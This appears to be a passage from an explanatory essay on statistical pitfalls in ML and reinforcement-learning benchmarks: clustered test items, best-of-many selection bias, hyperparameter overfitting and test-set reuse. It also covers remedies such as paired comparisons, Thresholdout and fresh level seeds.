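Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a language model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. Problems from the same template differ in details such as names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much the scores varied and how often an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score.

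| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of score | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The intervals were about equally wide in every row because the ordinary method doesn't account for the templates. Templates explained about three-quarters of the variation in success between problems, much more than similar groupings explain in many suites. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, a task's repository typically explained only 3.4%. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

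The usual correction, *clustered standard errors*, uses the observed correlations within each group. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, but added only 10% on another reading test. But the correction needs many groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with little data, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals.

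Resampling whole groups has the same difficulty. When Qiu tried it, 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software repositories and never with one, because a suite with one family can't show how much families differ.

Qiu solves this by estimating the correlation from earlier results on other problems or by other systems. On GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench, widening the intervals accordingly brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. The same approach could work for terrain or mazes if researchers published results for every level, and each evaluation would then help to plan the next.

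### The best of ten

Suppose ten methods are equally good, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 7.7 points above the true value, because the largest of ten such errors is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This gap grows as more methods are compared.

| Equal methods compared | Average overstatement of the best |
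|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |

The overstatement is smaller when the methods share their test levels, because an easy set of levels raises every score and so has little effect on which method wins. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement for ten methods falls to 5.4 points. It also falls if one method is clearly better than the rest, since luck then has less effect on which one is chosen.

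The ten "methods" can be ten versions of one method, or ten checkpoints from one training run. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers on Atari 100k had reported an agent's best score during training, while others reported its score at the end. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, partly because CURL's published result used the best score during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

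Language-model companies have had the same opportunity on a larger scale. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's policy allowed a few companies to test many variants and publish only the best result. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high. Some of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

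Selection also affects the settings of a learning algorithm, such as its learning rate. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) chose settings with automatic tuning tools, then used them to train again with new random seeds. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, the settings one tool found for PPO had an average score of 71 in tuning and 341 in the new runs, where lower is better. The environment hadn't changed, so the settings had suited the random seeds used in tuning.

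Using more runs for each setting did not reliably fix the problem. With five tuning runs, the same tool's average score (lower is better) was 79 in tuning and 465 afterwards. A simple random search with three runs did far better, with 88 in tuning and 99 afterwards. On Bigfish, one of the Procgen games, another tool's chosen setting did about five times worse in new runs than in tuning.

The choice of tuning environments also matters. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated thousands of experiments that tuned algorithms on some of six environments and compared them on all six. The conclusions varied noticeably more with two tuning environments than with three, and more still when each setting had only three training runs.

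### Using the same test again and again

Choosing the best of ten finished methods is a fairly mild form of test-set reuse, because an evaluator can correct for the ten comparisons. Researchers more often look at a test score, change the method and test again, so each version depends on earlier results. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the possible error for $k$ methods fixed in advance grows only with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. When each method can depend on earlier scores, the guarantee is exponentially worse in $k$.

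Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that using a held-out set to choose attributes can inflate the score on that set. They generated data with 10,000 attributes and labels unrelated to any of them, so no rule could predict the labels more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed related to the label in both the training data and a held-out set of 10,000 examples, then combined 500 of them into one rule. The rule scored over 63% on the held-out set and 50% on fresh data. The analyst used the held-out set only to check each attribute, not for training in the ordinary sense.

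In practice, tuning on the test set often does much less damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on image, signal and language tasks. In each experiment they tried 30 combinations of settings, then compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. On two of the benchmarks, tuning on the test set gained nothing in more than 40% of experiments, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. Where it raised the score, the average gain was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. Tuning every model on the test set hardly changed the rankings.

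Other evidence from supervised learning supports this. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of the tuning runs it analysed. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study that used fresh data to check about a hundred contests on the website Kaggle for overfitting to the public test set, and found little.

These results are less reassuring for a suite of eight mazes. Supervised test sets often have hundreds or thousands of examples. For the same number of methods fixed in advance, the error bound above is 35 times larger for eight levels than for 10,000 examples. Reinforcement learning results also vary more between training runs, so a method is more likely to be selected because it scored well by chance. The preserved rankings depended on tuning every model in the same way. If researchers tune a new method on the test mazes but copy the baseline's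 settings from an older paper, the new method has an unfair advantage.

### Getting more from the same levels

The cheapest improvement is to compare methods level by level. If policies A and B play the same levels, the variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu_A - \hat\mu_B) = \text{Var}(\hat\mu_A) + \text{Var}(\hat\mu_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat\mu_A, \hat\mu_B).$$

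Hard levels are usually hard for both policies, so the covariance is positive and the difference is more certain than you would infer from the separate error bars. Suppose both policies have a $\tau$ of 0.35, their success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across levels, and episodes are unlimited. Miller's formula for planning a test then gives 39 shared levels for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the 5% significance level. If each policy plays its own random levels, the same test needs 193 levels per policy.

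Pairing doesn't make either policy's own score more precise, and it removes only errors that the two policies share. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines pairing with a correction for multiple comparisons. The method treats the questions, or groups of related questions, as random draws. In a comparison of six language models on 1,497 shared questions, claims about which model beat which depended on both pairing and the correction.

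Tuning should use different levels from the final test. Eimer and colleagues recommend defining separate tuning and test sets from the start, for both the environments and the random seeds used in training. They also recommend giving every method, including the baselines, the same tuning budget. The split should keep related levels together. Qiu first divided the mathematics templates into two sets separately within each level of difficulty, and later noticed that most of the original questions behind the first set also had versions in the second. For the same reason, both versions of Labyrinth should go in the same set.

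Organisers can also limit what entrants learn from the test. Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and cap the number of private variants, for instance at three per company at a time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a leaderboard algorithm whose scores stay accurate even when entrants adapt their submissions to earlier feedback, and tests it on submissions from a Kaggle contest.

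Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, lets researchers check models against a hidden test set without revealing much of it. If a model's training and test scores are close, Thresholdout returns the training score. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

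The mathematical guarantee requires far more test examples than a small suite has. For 100 questions, errors below 10 points and 95% confidence, it requires about 1.4 million, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use. In their experiment 10,000 examples were enough, but that is still far more than a suite of eight or 51 scenarios provides.

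Where a generator can supply fresh scenarios, using them is a simpler answer. Researchers can finish all their tuning, draw several hundred new level seeds, run the final policies once and publish the seeds with the results. The next group should draw its own seeds. Hand-designed scenarios take a lot of work to replace, so suite organisers might retire a few at a time. New scenarios may be easier or harder than the old ones, so researchers should run a few unchanged baseline policies on both sets.
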